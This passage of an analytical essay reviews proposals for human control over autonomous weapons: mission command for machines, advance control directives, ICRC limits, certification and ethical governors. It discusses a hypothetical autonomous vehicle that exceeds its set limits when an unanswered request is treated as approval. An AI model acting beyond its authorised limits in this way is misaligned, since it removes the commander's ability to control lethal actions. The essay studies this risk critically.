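But the argument about being on notice assumes that someone finds out what went wrong. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that after a jammed mission it may be impossible to verify what the drone detected or targeted. The drone may also have destroyed itself in the attack. Without that information, the tenth mistake can look as unforeseeable as the first, and the gap grows. To rely on Schmitt's reply, an army needs a way to investigate strikes that nobody saw.

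One way to close the gap would be for a senior officer to agree in advance to accept responsibility for whatever the weapon does. The families would then have someone to hold responsible, but the officer could be punished for things the officer may not have been able to control, which is what Elish calls a crumple zone. Spadaro objects on similar grounds to changing the law so that whoever is nominally in control is always liable, because this would conflict with the principle that there is no punishment without fault.

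### What the critics want instead

Suchman concludes that states should prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. In a 2016 statement to the CCW, she argued that the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. Additional Protocol I essentially defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant, and leaves people to apply that definition with common sense. A supervisor can't make up for a weapon's inability to apply it this way, because automation keeps reducing the time for judgment.

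If supervision fails, it follows only that states shouldn't count on it as a safeguard. Justifying a ban also requires showing that the machine can't comply with the law by itself and that no other safeguard would be enough. Suchman's case for these further claims is fairly strong when the targets are people. It barely applies to weapons that attack missiles, and she excludes defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from uncrewed devices. The fuel-tank drone falls in between, because it looks for objects but can't obey the law in a town without taking account of people.

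She also asks why human control should be limited to the weapon. Citizens in whose name a state fights might demand control over the decision to go to war, and she cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq as an example of governments overriding them. This demand is serious, but it would apply equally to wars fought without autonomous weapons.

Philosophers disagree about whether Sparrow's argument supports a ban. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* calls the argument flawed and finds nothing morally wrong with autonomous weapons in principle. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow granted that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in some restricted settings is stronger than critics usually admit. He still called for a ban, but on the different ground that such weapons fail to respect the enemy's humanity.

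Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants a binding treaty with enforceable obligations for states that use unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that make them. He criticizes the CCW experts' 2026 text for giving those companies no responsibility. If the liability didn't depend on fault, it would cover the fuel-tank case without anyone having to prove what the commander knew. It would also discourage governments from letting the nearest officer take the blame. Companies would no doubt repeat Sparrow's point that a buyer who knows about a weapon's limitations accepts the risk, so a treaty would have to settle how companies and the state share the cost. Liability gives the families someone to claim against, but it would improve control over future drones only by making states and companies more careful.

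Others would change the form of control. Bode wants militaries to map how their staff work with AI and decide where they can leave more to the machine. She thinks leaving more to it may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets. Kalpouzos (2020), in *Double Elevation*, thinks a ban is unlikely to succeed and possibly aimed at the wrong thing. He worries that lawyers have begun to treat the law of war as something a computer could apply, and he wants them to defend the parts that depend on a person's judgment in a particular situation. Schwarz, despite her doubts, would keep "meaningful human control" as a legal concept because it at least guarantees some human involvement.

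Spadaro wants a person to have enough control over the weapon to be directly responsible for the wrongs it causes. She also insists that the weapon is a tool, meaning that it has no legal duties and can't be guilty of anything. The critics could accept this without giving up their main point. The fuel-tank drone is a tool in that sense, but the commander had no way of stopping it when it found the wrong tank.

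## Treating the machine as a subordinate or a teammate

The commander who lost contact with her drone would have been in much the same position if a patrol of soldiers had lost its radio. Armies are used to commanding people they can't watch or reach, and some military researchers think advanced machines should get orders the same way. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They find it paradoxical to build machines that can act by themselves and then restrict them so that people can control them.

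Sheridan also compared the machine with a human subordinate, but in his model the supervisor watches the work and intervenes. Under the newer proposal, the superior sets the purpose and the limits, and the machine chooses the means, possibly while out of contact with the superior.

### Mission command between people

Soldiers call this way of giving orders mission command. It goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian army. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of its general staff in 1857, believed that no plan holds with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so he wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders and leave the details to their subordinates. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), makes a similar argument that nobody knows enough, or can keep up well enough, to make every important decision in a battle.

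The superior explains the operation's purpose and intended result. The subordinate then has a duty to use initiative. If a lieutenant has orders to hold a bridge and the enemy starts crossing somewhere else, the lieutenant should realise that the purpose was to stop the crossing, and act on that. Commanders can delegate authority this way, but according to the manual they stay responsible for what their subordinates do.

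Commanding a human subordinate depends heavily on things outside the order itself. The superior and the subordinate have had similar training, so they understand an order the same way. They also share a lot of common sense about what nobody should do, even if it would help the mission. Soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and courts can punish them for crimes they commit.

### What a machine could have

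Robert Bunker, a security researcher, examined whether machines could fit into mission command in a 2020 paper for the Association of the U.S. Army. He pointed out that mission command was made for people, and that machines don't understand "honor, integrity or self-sacrifice". He thought machines could be competent and accept risk, but couldn't take part in mutual trust. His answer was "yes and no" for shared understanding, the commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative.

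Hepworth and colleagues change those four answers to "yes", with some qualifications. They base this on a fictional story they wrote, so it is an argument about what might be possible, not evidence about existing machines.

In the story, a commander sends a badly wounded soldier to a field hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle because aircraft can't reach the area. She chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to report back if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. When the vehicle raises too much dust, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3%, and informs her. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7%. The vehicle messages her but can't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. She approves afterwards.

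A good sergeant would probably have done the same, but this rule would allow a weapon to treat an unanswered request as approval. An armed drone might request permission to attack something outside its limits, get no reply, and attack because its purpose seemed to require it. Orders to weapons would therefore have to separate the limits that a machine may exceed for the sake of the mission from those it may never exceed.

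The four things that support mission command between people carry over to machines to different degrees.

Tests and exercises can give a commander good reason for confidence in a machine, but they don't establish that it interprets an order as she does. Hepworth and colleagues admit that researchers measure shared understanding only in humans and haven't defined it for machines.

Miller (2014), in *Trust and Delegation*, calls the unstated, common-sense rules behind an order its "backplane". For example, an American football captain who calls a "Hail Mary", a long pass to players far down the field, doesn't have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. Many drones have a few rules of this kind, such as flying to a set point if they lose the control signal, but only because an engineer thought of them. Today's large language models encode far more of these conventions than the machines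 Miller had in mind. But a program that only recognises vehicles encodes none of them, and Horowitz considers language models poorly suited to powering autonomous weapons.

**Refusing unlawful orders.** Miller says it isn't a subordinate's job to detect orders that would have bad consequences, though it helps if the subordinate can. That may be acceptable for a factory robot, but soldiers have a legal duty to refuse some orders. Engineers can make a drone reject any target on a no-strike list. This safeguard is useful but covers only cases that somebody foresaw, while a soldier can refuse an order that nobody imagined. An officer who wants to massacre villagers also needs soldiers who are willing to do it, whereas with drones he only has to get around their built-in prohibitions.

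Sparrow argued that nobody can punish a machine, because it can't suffer. A machine doesn't need the threat of punishment to follow its instructions, and an army can withdraw or reprogram one that performs badly. But a machine can't answer for its choice of means the way a lieutenant does under mission command. A commander who leaves that choice to a machine therefore has more to answer for herself, although she may know less about how it will act than she would about a lieutenant.

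### Advance control directives

The phrase "meaningful human command" comes from the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt. Her chapter *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would record what an autonomous system may and may not do while it is out of human reach. She modelled it on the advance care directive in medicine, in which patients record which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

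Devitt considers three situations: many machines act at once, a machine acts too fast for people to follow, or it does so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. The commander prepares for these situations in simulation, with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They can slow a simulated cyber defence enough to examine each decision, or speed up an underwater vehicle's long, uneventful voyage. The commander then signs the directive.

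She suggests that the directive cover nine topics. They are the system's capabilities and weaknesses, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, its legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for which function, safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines, and the records needed for a later review.

Orders to people leave room for interpretation, but Devitt expects orders to machines to be more analytical, with many more options and branches. The officer who writes them needs patience and attention to detail more than courage under fire.

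Devitt acknowledges that the poor record of advance care directives is a problem for her model. There is a lot of evidence that they fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illness develops in ways that patients and doctors didn't plan for. She replies that designers can limit a machine to a few functions, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. This is convincing for her simpler examples, such as robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, but less so for a drone over a town, where the surroundings can change even if the drone doesn't.

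The hospital also differs from the battlefield because a doctor or relative at the bedside can interpret the patient's directive and see that something unexpected has happened, while a drone out of contact has no one to do this. Devitt herself mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed plan in phases nearly led to disaster for the British. A directive with hundreds of branches is also a detailed plan, and armies adopted mission command because such plans fail.

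The directive seems more useful for establishing responsibility than for control. It records what a named commander knew and authorised. Devitt adds that a commander who signs after a partial or misleading briefing hasn't really made the decision, just as a patient's consent means little if the doctors withheld the facts. The record could help an investigator determine whether the commander or whoever briefed her was at fault.

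### Calling a play

"Playbook" delegation is quicker. *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation* (Miller and Parasuraman, 2007) borrowed the idea from sports teams, which name plans they have practised. The operator calls a plan by name and can then adjust it. The operator and the software must share a model of which tasks make up each plan.

Miller's *Delegation Architectures* describes a prototype for planning missions by unmanned combat aircraft. An operator who wants to stop the enemy from using an airfield selects "Airfield Denial" and marks a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point on a map. The software defines this kind of mission as flying in, attacking and flying out, with an attack on air defences if needed. It works out the rest of the plan and warns the operator if the plan isn't feasible, for example because the aircraft don't have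 enough fuel. In extreme cases, the operator can produce a workable plan for several aircraft with five selections.

An operator who wants more control can choose the aircraft, the formation or the route. Miller lists five kinds of instruction that an operator can give a machine, alone or in combination: a goal, a plan, things to avoid, things to include, and the value of different outcomes.

Delegation avoids one of the Defense Science Board's objections to levels of automation, because it doesn't keep a vehicle at one level for a whole mission. The operator can specify the attack closely and leave the flight home to the software. In *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people directed up to eight simulated robots in a game of capture the flag by calling plays, steering by hand or combining the two. The researchers found that delegation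 improved performance. But the game had fixed rules and no bystanders, so the result is only limited evidence of how well a play would work in a town.

A play can also hide decisions. If the operator makes five selections, the software makes the rest, and an operator in a hurry may not look at them. But people can inspect the software's plan before launch, which they can't do with a choice that a learned system will make in flight.

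### A patrol order for a drone

Suppose a commander tells a lieutenant: "Patrol the river between the two bridges tonight and stop the enemy getting vehicles across." The lieutenant needs little more than that. An armed drone would need something like this:

| Part of the order | Instruction to the drone | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keep enemy vehicles from crossing before 5 a.m. | Whether a particular attack would serve the purpose |
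| Area and time | The river and 200 metres of each bank between the bridges, from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. | What to do about a crossing just outside the area |
| Permitted targets | Military ferries and pontoons carrying vehicles | Who is using the pontoon |
| Forbidden targets | Civilian boats, medical transport, people who are surrendering, and any craft with civilians aboard | How to tell civilians from soldiers in the dark |
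| Report back | Before attacking any craft with people aboard, if the sensors disagree, or if vehicles cross outside the area | What to do if nobody answers |
| Stop | On recall, if a sensor fails, or after five minutes without a link: cease attacks and fly home | How to guard the river if the enemy jams the link |

At two in the morning, villagers flee across the river on a pontoon the army abandoned, taking a tractor with them. The lieutenant might recognise them as villagers, or send somebody closer to look. The drone detects a pontoon carrying a vehicle, which is a permitted target, but can't tell whether the people aboard are civilians. A ban on attacking any craft with people aboard would protect the villagers, but also nearly every military ferry, because ferries have crews. Under the order, the drone must therefore refer the decision to a person, which puts a human in the loop for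 this attack.

If the link is down, the condition for stopping determines what the drone does. This drone flies home, which keeps the villagers safe but also lets an enemy with a jammer clear the river of drones. The commander could instead let the drone attack if nobody answers, and accept the risk to people like the villagers. The written order forces her to make this choice before launch and records it, though it doesn't make the choice easier.

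The form of the instruction also matters. A prohibition on harming civilians would not let the software sacrifice the villagers to stop the crossing. If the commander instead used Miller's method of assigning values to outcomes and made protecting civilians a priority, the software might sacrifice them because stopping the crossing had a high enough value.

### Teammates or powerful tools?

Hepworth and colleagues want to go beyond delegation and treat machines as teammates. Researchers who study "human-autonomy teaming" argue that people and machines work better together if they coordinate as human teams do, by keeping each other informed, explaining what they are doing and developing a common picture of the task. An article on DVIDS, the US military's media service, gives the example of a soldier who tells a robot to take equipment up a hill and wait there for an hour. That is much easier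 than entering the same instruction with buttons and switches.

In 2007, Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued against treating robots as teammates. They said robots lack a humanlike understanding of a situation and a sense of self, so people would not come to trust them as they trust human teammates. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman thinks designers should build powerful tools instead. He points out that more automation doesn't have to reduce human control. For example, a digital camera sets focus and exposure automatically, but the photographer still chooses the picture.

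An example from Hepworth and colleagues supports the sceptics. They imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training makes it favour familiar data when it selects a beacon to follow. The soldiers may conclude that it has grown attached to the sergeant and start treating it like the platoon's dog. Calling the vehicle a teammate would make this mistake easier to make, and soldiers in combat might rely on a loyalty that doesn't exist.

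A tool can be built to do most of what the teaming researchers want, such as speak plainly, give regular updates and warn about problems. Calling the machine a "teammate" also suggests that it shares the team's commitment, and there is little reason to believe that. But Shneiderman's example is a camera, which has a person holding it, so his advice helps less with a drone that has lost its link. The practical question there is what the commander should have delegated.

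### Machines that direct people

All these proposals leave a person in charge, but Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, predict that machines will direct people in many parts of war. Scharre had compared teams of people and machines to a centaur, which has a human head and a horse's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect these teams to be more like a minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body.

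Their main reason is that thinking has proved easier to automate than moving. Software can combine data from drones, satellites and radio intercepts to identify and rank targets, but robots still struggle with mud, forests and loading a gun. So it may be easier to replace the officer who picks the targets than the crew that loads the weapon. Amazon's warehouses already work this way. Software decides what workers fetch and from where. It also stores goods wherever that saves time, so the workers couldn't find them without it.

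This can happen without any army deciding to put a machine in command. A headset that marks threats is at first only advisory. But soldiers tend to trust a system that is usually right, and anyone who overrules it may be putting comrades in danger, so its advice eventually has the force of an order. Sparrow and Henschke suspect that the Phalanx gun is already a minotaur in this sense, because its operators are unlikely to contradict it.

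They also think there is a moral case for minotaurs, which may win battles, save soldiers' lives and prevent attacks on friendly forces. They consider two philosophical objections. Kant held that people must never treat others merely as means, and it is hard to see how a machine could respect soldiers in this way. In the republican tradition of political thought, people are unfree if they live under someone's arbitrary power. A machine's power over soldiers looks arbitrary because the machine can't give reasons or respond to them.

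Sparrow and Henschke reply that human officers also use soldiers for larger purposes, and that soldiers accept this when they enlist. The reply seems incomplete, because a soldier can ask an officer for reasons and an army can try the officer for a criminal order. Sparrow and Henschke still sense something wrong with letting machines send people to their deaths. They add that if it is wrong for machines to give people orders, it is hard to see how it could be right to let them kill people.

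The prediction is more convincing for supply depots than for combat. A warehouse, like the welding cell, is a closed place with no opponent, whereas an enemy can feed false data to the software that picks targets. A human gun crew might notice that something is wrong, if its officers give it time to ask. In a 2024 study that Hepworth and colleagues cite, US military cadets were more willing to deploy with teams in which people directed the machines than with teams in which machines directed the people. That preference may slow the change, but it won't prevent it if the other side's minotaurs keep winning.

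### Uncrewed aircraft with crewed fighters

Sparrow and Henschke accept that robots operate more easily in the air, where they don't need to handle objects or cross rough ground. The US Air Force's wingman programme, Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), therefore shows which arrangement between humans and machines an air force chooses when the machines' physical limits matter less.

The programme's two prototypes, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, first flew in 2025. By September 2026 the FQ-42 was flying alongside crewed fighters, but teaming trials had not yet begun (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). In October, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that an F-22 pilot had directed an FQ-44 in flight, the first time an F-22 pilot had done so. The pilot acted as a "quarterback"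 and gave the aircraft high-level directives (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

This is closer to calling a play than to flying a drone by remote control, and it matches Kendall's description from 2022. Neither this nor the FQ-42's first missile launch from its internal weapons bay, over the Mojave Desert, establishes how much the aircraft may decide in an attack. The target was digital (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*), so the launch tested the aircraft and its missile more than the pilot's role.

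The Air Force still describes a person as making the lethal decisions, but it hasn't worked out how that person will cope with the mental load. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior acquisition officer, said on 1 December 2026 that the load on operators was already "literally overwhelming". In Trevithick's report *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (2026), Cropsey says that systems will collect data from every available sensor, interpret it and pass the result to whoever decides "where to point, what to shoot". He wants that decision to be largely intuitive for a person under the pressure of combat.

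A simple display would help the pilot. But if it reduces a crowded sky to one obvious target, the software largely determines what the pilot orders the drone to do, as it does for the pilot in Sparrow's example, who relies on the software's icons.

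## Limiting, certifying and constraining the weapon

A pilot who only confirms suggestions on a screen is a weak safeguard. Some lawyers, engineers and philosophers would rather rely on limits to what the weapon may attack, its test results, and design features that make some attacks impossible. Commanders already set some limits when they plan a mission. These proposals would write such limits into law or build them into the weapon.

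### Limits on targets, area, time and scale

*Autonomous weapons* sets out the ICRC's 2021 recommendations, which would ban two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict the rest. The bans cover weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and weapons that apply force directly to people rather than to objects. Other autonomous weapons would face limits on the type of target and, in the version the ICRC (2026) published in March, on duration, scale and area. The ICRC wants states to agree on these rules before the suffering is evident, as they did with exploding bullets in 1868 and later with blinding lasers.

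An autonomous weapon strikes whatever fits a general "target profile", in the ICRC's term. Limits on the area, duration and scale of its use make up for how little its user knows about the specific target. In a small area and a short period, fewer things can fit the profile by mistake, and the commander's information has less time to go out of date. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any hour that civilians the commander doesn't know about will come near a possible target. Over half an hour the chance is about 2.5%, and over six hours it is about 26%. A limit on scale caps the number of strikes, so a faulty weapon might make one mistake instead of twenty.

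Such limits still work when the weapon loses radio contact. An inspector can also check a timer or a boundary in the software far more easily than an operator's state of mind.

The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. Scharre told Defense One (2021) to expect a debate about what "unpredictable" means, and the ICRC has itself used the word very broadly. It argued in 2019 that the consequences of using autonomous weapons are unpredictable because the user is uncertain about the specific target and about when and where the strike will happen. That is true to some degree even of the Phalanx, so the scope of the ban depends on what counts as "sufficiently" predictable. On a workable reading, a commander would need to know what kinds of object the weapon attacks and what it tends to mistake for them, but not which particular radar it will hit. Harpy could pass that test because it looks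 for one sort of signal, but a drone that learned to recognise tanks might not.

The ban on targeting people also covers less than it seems to. A weapon that targets lorries or ferries kills whoever is aboard, and the drone that dived into a fuel tank behind a petrol station was attacking an object. The ban would remove the weapons that have to distinguish fighters from civilians, which is the hardest task. Protecting people near a permitted target depends on the limits on time and place, and the ICRC leaves states to set the numbers. Existing law won't set them either. The ICRC told the UN Secretary-General that the law already prohibits some autonomous weapons, but that states disagree about which limits follow from it.

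### Different rules for different weapons

A time limit that suits a weapon used at sea may be far too long for one used over a town. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) conclude that no single rule works for all weapons. They start from three roles for the person controlling the weapon. A "fail-safe actor" stops a malfunctioning weapon from hitting civilians. An "accountability attractor" is involved enough in the attack for a court to hold them responsible if it is a crime. A "moral agency enactor" ensures that a moral agent, rather than a machine, makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

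The fail-safe role depends on people and machines making different mistakes. In tests, image-recognition programs have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles, which hardly any soldier would do. So even if a machine makes fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, it will make some that almost any soldier would have caught.

Amoroso and Tamburrini think the Dutch "wider loop" is too lenient. It suits attacks on objects that planners have already located, but it leaves a weapon unrestrained when it attacks targets that appear later. Requiring a human choice in every attack is too strict for missile defences such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome. Giving a human supervisor a veto over every weapon wouldn't work either, since militaries will keep building faster attacking weapons until the supervisor has only the illusion of control.

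They propose a set of "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and the way the weapon works, and the "then" part sets a level of control on a scale adapted from Sharkey's.

| Use of the weapon | Least human control they would accept |
|---|---|
| Any use that states haven't agreed to treat as an exception | A person chooses the target, if only from a list (level 2) |
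| Attack on a military objective that people identified during planning | A person confirms that nothing relevant has changed and approves the attack (level 3) |
| Attack on people, or on objects with people in them, where there are no civilians, as on the high seas | A person checks for anyone who is out of the fight and approves the attack (level 3) |
| Purely defensive use against objects, such as incoming missiles | A person supervises and can veto (level 4) |

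They consider full autonomy (level 5) incompatible with meaningful human control. Loitering, learned behaviour and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so each is a reason to require level 1 or 2.

Under the Red Cross plan, a weapon that neither ban covers is legal within limits. Amoroso and Tamburrini reverse this default by requiring a person to choose the target unless states have agreed on an exception. A state then couldn't field a new weapon and argue afterwards that nobody had banned it.

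Getting states to agree on the exceptions would be difficult. At the CCW conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold. Amoroso and Tamburrini have also changed one of the exceptions themselves. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, their earlier report for ICRAC, accepted a veto for weapons that defend any site or vehicle with people in it, whereas the 2021 version accepts one only for defensive weapons that fire at objects. They suggest that states could negotiate outside the CCW, as states did over anti-personnel mines, but the major military powers could then stay away. The if-then form would still be useful with a more permissive default, because a government would have to specify how much control each weapon needs in each place.

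### A sequence for the officer who launches

Even with treaty rules, an officer must still decide whether to launch a particular weapon on a given occasion. In *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Kwik (2022) collected the demands that states, campaigners and scholars made between 2013 and 2021 and arranged them in the order the officer would need them.

The officer begins by understanding how the weapon works, what the area is like, and how each will affect the other, including what the enemy may do to interfere. The officer then decides whether to use the weapon at all, a decision Kwik calls the "ultimate form of human control". An officer who goes ahead then limits what can happen, for example by restricting the permitted targets, switching off any learning in the field, setting a boundary and a time limit, or closing a road to civilians. In this scheme, predictability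 and accountability result from doing these steps properly and are not separate steps.

The steps can also compensate for one another. An officer who finds the software hard to understand can confine the weapon to a smaller area for a shorter time. But the officer must have some minimum understanding, and Kwik has argued elsewhere, with Tom van Engers, that too little rules out lawful use altogether. The scheme doesn't specify that minimum. It also leaves open whether the officer needs a live link to the weapon, because the sources contradict each other.

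Kwik believes the scheme closes the responsibility gap, since an officer who has gone through these steps can't plead ignorance. That argument works well for reckless officers, but the gap remains for first mistakes that nobody could have foreseen.

### Certifying the weapon

M. L. Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, doubts that having a person control the weapon makes attacks safer. Her article *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019) uses two attacks that went wrong with people in charge to argue for "meaningful human certification" instead of meaningful human control.

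In April 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. Someone on an airborne radar plane had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the zone, but the controller on the same plane who was talking to the F-15s didn't know. One investigation found 130 contributing human errors. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process missed the mistake.

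Cummings treats the two cases differently because the helicopters were moving and unidentified, while the warehouse was a fixed building. In 2019 she considered computer vision far too unreliable for targets like the helicopters. But pilots under time pressure are also bad at identifying them, and she argues that if a machine ever proved better, militaries would be obliged to use it. For fixed and well-mapped targets, she thinks machines already do better than people. A Tomahawk cruise missile can fly more than 1,000 miles and strike with metre precision, and it doesn't get tired or frightened.

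She would therefore require two certifications. Senior people would certify that a target is legitimate under stated conditions, and tests would have to show that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than a person would. She would also end the legal protection that American manufacturers have when their weapons cause battlefield accidents.

The helicopter case supports her argument better than the embassy case does, because certifying the weapon protects people from panic and bad aim but doesn't correct a bad target list. In Belgrade, people had time to check the target and still certified the wrong one. A Tomahawk with the same coordinates would have hit the same building. A late check that identified the building as an embassy might have saved the journalists, whether a pilot or a machine made it.

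Proving that a weapon is better than a person is also hard. If it identifies its target correctly in 300 trials out of 300, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 1%. This holds only if the battlefield resembles the trials, and the enemy will try to make it different. Cummings describes a program that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but not in unusual ones, which are common on a battlefield. An enemy who discovers such a weakness can exploit it repeatedly, so an error that was rare in testing may become frequent in war.

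Testing against an opponent therefore has to show more than good average performance. Testers could give a hostile team a copy of the weapon and plenty of time to try to fool it with decoys, jamming and new tactics. Human crews should face the same conditions, since decoys fool people too. Testers would need to compare the kinds of mistake as well as the number, because a weapon that makes two errors in a hundred isn't obviously better than a crew that makes five if both of the weapon's errors are strikes on school buses. The weapon should also detect when its surroundings no longer resemble the trials, and break off. Its certificate has to lapse when the enemy adapts. Cummings conceded that engineers didn't know how to test learned systems for conditions that nobody had foreseen, so her standard could keep such weapons out of service for a long time.

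### Weapons that refuse

The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the part that fires. It checks each proposed attack against stored rules drawn from the law of war and the rules of engagement. It blocks any attack that would break a prohibition or that the robot's orders don't call for.

Arkin worried about how often soldiers break the law. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, he thought machines might do better because they feel no fear or anger and engineers can program them to be more cautious about firing. He also acknowledged "daunting problems", such as building sensors and software that recognise targets better than people do. The governor depends on solving that problem because it can only apply its rules to the description of the scene that the sensors supply. If the software has labelled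 a hospital a barracks, a rule against attacking hospitals will not prevent the attack.

Smith (2016), in *Controlling Humans and Machines*, considers how machines can restrain people, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Launch codes for nuclear missiles and locks that recognise a gun's owner already do this, and a virtual boundary could stop a weapon from firing at a hospital. An attack would then require an informed human decision, but the machine could still block it. A bomb programmed to reject the coordinates of every known embassy might not have hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, provided its list was more accurate than the CIA's maps.

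A machine that wrongly refuses a command can leave soldiers unable to defend themselves. Similar fears slowed the adoption of such devices early in the Cold War, when US Strategic Air Command generally resisted technical safeguards on nuclear weapons because they might interfere with the weapons' use in a war. Smith worries that the slogan of "human control" will strengthen such resistance by making any limit on a soldier's discretion look suspect.

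He also finds that there can be no clear difference between restraining an attack and starting one. One could say that Harpy attacks radars by itself, or equally that a person attacks everything in the search area and Harpy spares whatever isn't a radar. A practical test is whether the attack would still be acceptable if the machine's filter failed and excluded nothing. A pilot who aims at one warehouse, with a bomb that can abort the strike, passes this test if the warehouse is a lawful target. Harpy's operators fail it because nobody could justify attacking everything in the search area, so they are relying on the machine to choose the targets.

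Smith adds that even a good filter may make people more willing to launch the weapon, because they expect it to block attacks on unlawful targets. They may then hand over more of the decision to the weapon than they realise.

### No supervision during the attack

Wood (2026) defends weapons that nobody can watch or stop after launch. Wood argues that the person who launches one can keep both control and responsibility by choosing the rules it follows, much as someone who sets a thermostat controls the temperature without monitoring it.

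The argument holds only if states and commanders act in good faith, whoever launches the weapon knows its weaknesses, and the weapon does not learn in the field. Its user must also set narrow limits on place and time and specify what counts as a target. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer, so a competent officer would keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night when farmers are at home. The officer could also add a camera and require all the sensors to agree before the weapon strikes.

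Wood calls such a weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what the officer has decided. Software that recommends targets can be "will-offloading" when the person approves every strike but has stopped thinking about them. This reverses the usual ranking, in which a weapon with a human in the loop is considered safer. Schwarz has a similar worry about target lists.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make the best objection to this arrangement, which they call "boxed autonomy." They argue that when a weapon searches a box for targets, a link is missing between the person's decision and the object the weapon hits. They make an exception if the box is so small and the time so short that each strike can be reliably traced to a human choice. British experience with the Brimstone missile suggests that some militaries have shared this concern. An early version could only find its own targets, which was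 incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force sought a modification that let a person mark the target with a laser.

Wood replies that all weapons carry some risk of hitting the wrong thing. A soldier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters controls the grenade, even if a civilian turns out to be inside. But a grenade goes off within seconds, and the soldier knows that someone is firing from that building. Wood also says that a person who fires blindly into the air has meaningful control of the gun but is using it negligently. If control means so little, it doesn't protect anyone, and safety depends entirely on the precautions. Wood accepts that these must increase with distance and time, so the question is again how large the box may be.

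### A six-hour hunt for radars

Suppose a commander sends a loitering munition to hunt air-defence radars for six hours over a district with several towns. (The newer Harpy NG can search for up to nine.) Like Harpy, the munition follows hand-written rules, and nobody can call it back. In the fifth hour, the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital and switches it on. The radar may still be a lawful target, but someone would have to weigh its value against the danger to the patients. Nobody does, and the munition dives at the radar.

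The two Red Cross bans probably don't apply, since the munition attacks objects and its users understand what sets it off. Whether the mission is acceptable then depends on its limits. Six hours might be acceptable over open sea but is hard to justify over towns. Amoroso and Tamburrini would forbid the mission anywhere, because no person chooses or approves the radar as a target. That would protect the patients, but an enemy who could jam the link could also protect every radar in the district.

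Kwik's sequence would make the commander notice that the munition can't detect a hospital. A careful commander would then cut the time, exclude the towns or choose another weapon, but the sequence doesn't prevent a commander from using the munition without these changes.

Certification could give a misleading result. If testers measured only whether the munition finds and hits radars, it might pass easily. Cummings also wants weapons to respond to unexpected events and follow the rules of engagement better than people would. The munition would fail that test if the testers thought of moving a radar next to a hospital.

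A built-in block on strikes within, say, 300 metres of any hospital on a stored map would have worked here at little expense. It wouldn't protect a field hospital set up after the map was last updated, and jamming of satellite navigation could leave the munition unable to fix its position reliably. The enemy would also learn to place its radars near hospitals.

Wood could accept the mission if the commander had good reason to think that radars would stay away from civilians for six hours, but that is a poor assumption because enemies move their radars to survive. The commander could instead launch six munitions an hour apart, each with a one-hour limit and an up-to-date map, and check the district again before each launch. This would use more munitions, and each would need a harmless place to come down if it found no target, but no strike would rely on a human check much more than an hour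 old.

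## How well people supervise automated weapons

A commander who splits a six-hour hunt into six short ones relies on somebody to check properly before each launch. Every rule that puts a person in or on the loop likewise depends on that person noticing when the machine is wrong. The evidence on whether people notice is patchy. It consists of a theory from process plants, inquiries into a few disasters, and experiments that mostly used students or the general public. It suggests that people supervise tolerably well when they can check the machine against something else, and badly when they can't.

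### What automation leaves to the supervisor

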